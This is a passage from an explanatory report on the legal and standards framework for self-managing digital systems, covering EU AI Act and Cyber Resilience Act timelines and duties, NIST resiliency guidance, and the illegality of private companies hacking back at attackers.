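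These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
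| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15: high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15: AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from Cuatrecasas, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, both give December 2027 as the date for Annex III.

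Many self-managing systems will fall outside Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act, which apply only to high-risk AI. Annex III classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, but the Act's recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. An AI that balances a power grid could therefore count as high-risk, while one that only looks for intruders on the grid's computers probably would not.

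The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more software, because it applies to most products with digital elements sold in the EU. Manufacturers must already give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027 they must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and they must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Where automatic updates are appropriate, this form of self-repair must be on by default, but users keep the final authority because they must be able to postpone updates or opt out.

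NIST's guidance is voluntary for most private companies. Its main publication on cyber resiliency, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), lists 14 techniques, including redundancy, diversity, restricted privileges and regular renewal of components. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), which is more specific about machines that repair themselves, calls for protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting corruption and restoring a sound version. It applies the principle of external authority to a single computer. Each job relies on a small trusted component that the ordinary firmware can't alter, and updates need a valid digital signature.

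Striking back at an attacker's machines is generally illegal for private companies. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both prohibit unauthorised access to a computer. The US act has no exception for self-defence, and bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 to permit some forms of striking back did not pass. Governments have wider powers. In 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to remove attackers' software from hundreds of hacked email servers without first asking the owners, and a 2025 Japanese law lets the authorities disable servers used in serious attacks. A company's automatic defence can block traffic, isolate the company's own machines and send evidence to the police, but it has no authority to act on machines outside the company's network.
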